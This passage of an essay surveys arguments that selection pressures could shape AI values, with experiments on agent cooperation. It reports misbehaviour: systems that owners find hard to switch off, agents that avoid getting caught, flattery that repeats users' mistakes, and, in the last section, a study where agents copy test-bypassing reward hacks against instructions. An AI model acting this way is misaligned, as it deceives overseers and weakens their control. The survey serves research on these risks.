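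Distance would make it difficult for a singleton to prevent selection. Millidge calculates that a mind the size of the Earth could think at about human speed, while one spread around a star would have perhaps one thought every few minutes. A mind spanning two stars would take years to complete a thought, so it would have to delegate distant decisions to successors, whose values might diverge from its own. Millidge compares parts of a large mind that begin to reproduce for their own benefit to cancer, and a singleton would need something like the body's defences against them. The singleton would also have to last, and Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a million years of such rule would cover only a small part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

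Creating a singleton might be worse than failing to create one. Bostrom admits that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that the rulers of a worldwide tyranny would have no outside country where they could see a better way of life. The regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help it stay in power.

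Carlsmith similarly fears that people who call for more control usually imagine the version they would like best, and may get a cruel or incompetent one instead. He compares preventing rival values from growing to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least from agents with locust-like values.

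A singleton could also make an honest mistake permanent. A world government founded in 1700 to preserve its members' values would probably have preserved slavery. Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments and intervene only if they threatened its constitution. But a government that can revise its values can also lose good ones, and whoever controls the revisions has enormous power. Narrower restrictions would reduce these dangers. If only a few kinds of value have an unfair advantage, as a member of Carlsmith's audience suggested, a government could prevent those from gaining power, provided it recognised them early, and leave everything else alone.

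### Many AI systems in competition

The best-known early statement of the pessimists' case about AI systems comes from Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection may become the main force shaping these systems and tends to produce selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have all the same options, plus some illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects them to do better overall. He thinks that competition will also favour systems that gather resources and systems that their owners find hard to switch off. As companies hand over more decisions, including the design of new AI systems, human intentions will matter less. A careful developer cannot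 prevent this alone, because others will build less scrupulous agents.

The extra options are an advantage only if other people don't know about them. A customer might well pay more for an agent that reliably obeys the law, just as people prefer friends who won't desert them. Hendrycks's historical evidence also does not fully support his conclusion. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas the later AlphaZero taught itself and is much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, so competition did erode something people value, but opaque systems are not necessarily selfish.

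*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, is the main published reply. It draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners gain more control over it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. He argues that people can select helpful, unaggressive AI systems, just as they selected friendly, obedient dogs, even in a highly competitive race.

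In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and writes that it works in computers as well as in living things. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they competed and reproduced without human supervision. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely that is and how well people can control the process in the meantime.

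Domestication can produce aggressive animals, as Muir found with his hens. Breeders select for the trait they measure and for whatever helps to produce it. Hendrycks makes a similar point about AI systems that only appear useful. People reward a system for answers they believe to be true, so a system may score higher by repeating their mistakes than by correcting them. Human selection can therefore favour honesty only as far as people can recognise it.

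### What selects among AI systems now

People and their software currently do most of the selecting, at several stages.

| Process | What it changes or chooses | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The numerical settings, or weights, of a model | A high score from a person or program |
| Developers' decisions | Which version to release or build on | Test results, safety, expected sales |
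| Buyers' decisions | Which model to use | Usefulness, price, trust |
| Imitation among developers | Designs, data and methods | Results that rivals can see |

None of these requires a model to reproduce. In nature a trait spreads because its bearers leave more descendants, but in training developers set the standard and can penalise a behaviour that would help a model spread. Training also gradually adjusts a single model, whereas natural selection changes the number of individuals of each kind.

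A million copies of a model share the same weights, so they count as only one variant in selection among models. If developers released four versions a year, and each release counted as a generation, a value with a 1% disadvantage would take 114 years to fall from 99% of models to half. With a 10% disadvantage, the same fall would take eleven years. Buyers can exert much stronger selection by abandoning a model within months, but they mostly respond to what they can see. They may quickly reject rudeness or obvious lies while having almost no effect on what a model would do if it had the chance to escape supervision.

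This would change if AI systems controlled their own copying, or designed and trained their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks's argument would then apply more directly, and a system's values could affect its success even if no person had chosen those values.

### Whether AI systems would develop values like ours

Millidge hopes that even if selection continues, it might favour cooperation among AI systems, as it did among humans. He isn't sure AI systems would meet the conditions he lists for cooperation. They should easily meet two of them, because they could remember a betrayal from sixty years ago and communicate by passing their internal states directly to one another.

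Systems are less certain to have roughly equal power, because one might improve much faster than the others. Byrnes adds that a system able to copy itself could fill every new computer chip with another copy, which would then help to acquire more chips. Such a system would have less need for help from others. Exact copies have a relatedness of one, so by Hamilton's rule they should help one another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. They could cooperate perfectly among themselves while treating everyone else ruthlessly.

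AI systems might also merge. Millidge thinks this could undermine the usual theory of cooperation, which assumes separate agents with fixed preferences. In an example from a commenter on his talk, a system that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power merges with a much stronger one that wants paperclips. The combined system would care 1% about staples and 99% about paperclips, and both sides might do better than if they fought. Such a merger could protect a weak value from selection, since its share would no longer shrink. But the weaker party would have to trust the combined system to keep to the terms of the merger, which is the same problem that countries face with a jointly built treaty machine.

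If AI systems could read one another's minds, they might prevent nearly all cheating. Millidge thinks this could produce far more cooperation than humans manage, though loyalty and indignation would then serve little purpose. More computing power could also make moral rules unnecessary, but only if agents could predict rivals who also had more of it.

Unlike Bostrom's ruthless uploads, present-day language models learn from human writing, so they start with detailed knowledge of human values. Millidge thinks this makes it easier to give them such values, and suggests making as many AI systems as possible share them so that they can combine against the exceptions. But a system can have this knowledge without caring about what people value, and a friendly majority would have to act before a ruthless minority outgrew it.

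### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to put language models into evolutionary contests. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Players that scored well gained more places in the next phase. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves.

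The models generally survived, and some increased their share. Google's Gemini models exploited players who always cooperated and retaliated against cheats. OpenAI's models went on cooperating even in hostile conditions, where this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. In the harshest setting, each round had a 75% chance of being the last. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a partner who punishes cheats would earn an average of 4, against 5 for cheating at once, so generosity was a disadvantage.

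The tournaments show that models differ in ways that selection could act on. They do not show which models will spread outside the game, because the researchers chose the payoffs and the rule for turning success into more places in the tournament. Buyers may prefer a cooperative assistant to one that wins at the prisoner's dilemma.

An experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) came closer to cultural evolution. Agents could give resources to others, who received twice what the giver lost. After each generation the more successful half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Under the same selection rule, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in between. Runs with the same model could also turn out quite differently, depending on how the group happened to start.

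*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spreads among AI agents at work. Its 17 experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

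Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read a record of their teammates' work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Official approval strongly affected copying. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But rejection did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

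Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

These results show imitation, not selection over generations. A method passed from one agent to another, but the models' weights never changed, and agents that cheated did not leave more copies of themselves. The habit also did not last well. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the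 rule on their second problem.

The habit could evolve only if something passed it on, for example if a developer trained the next model on records of accepted work. Vaid treats the effect of such training as an open question. Selection could then act on differences between models, because not all of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A developer who counted only passed tests would still score it below the models that cheated, but one who checked the code against hidden tests would score it above them.
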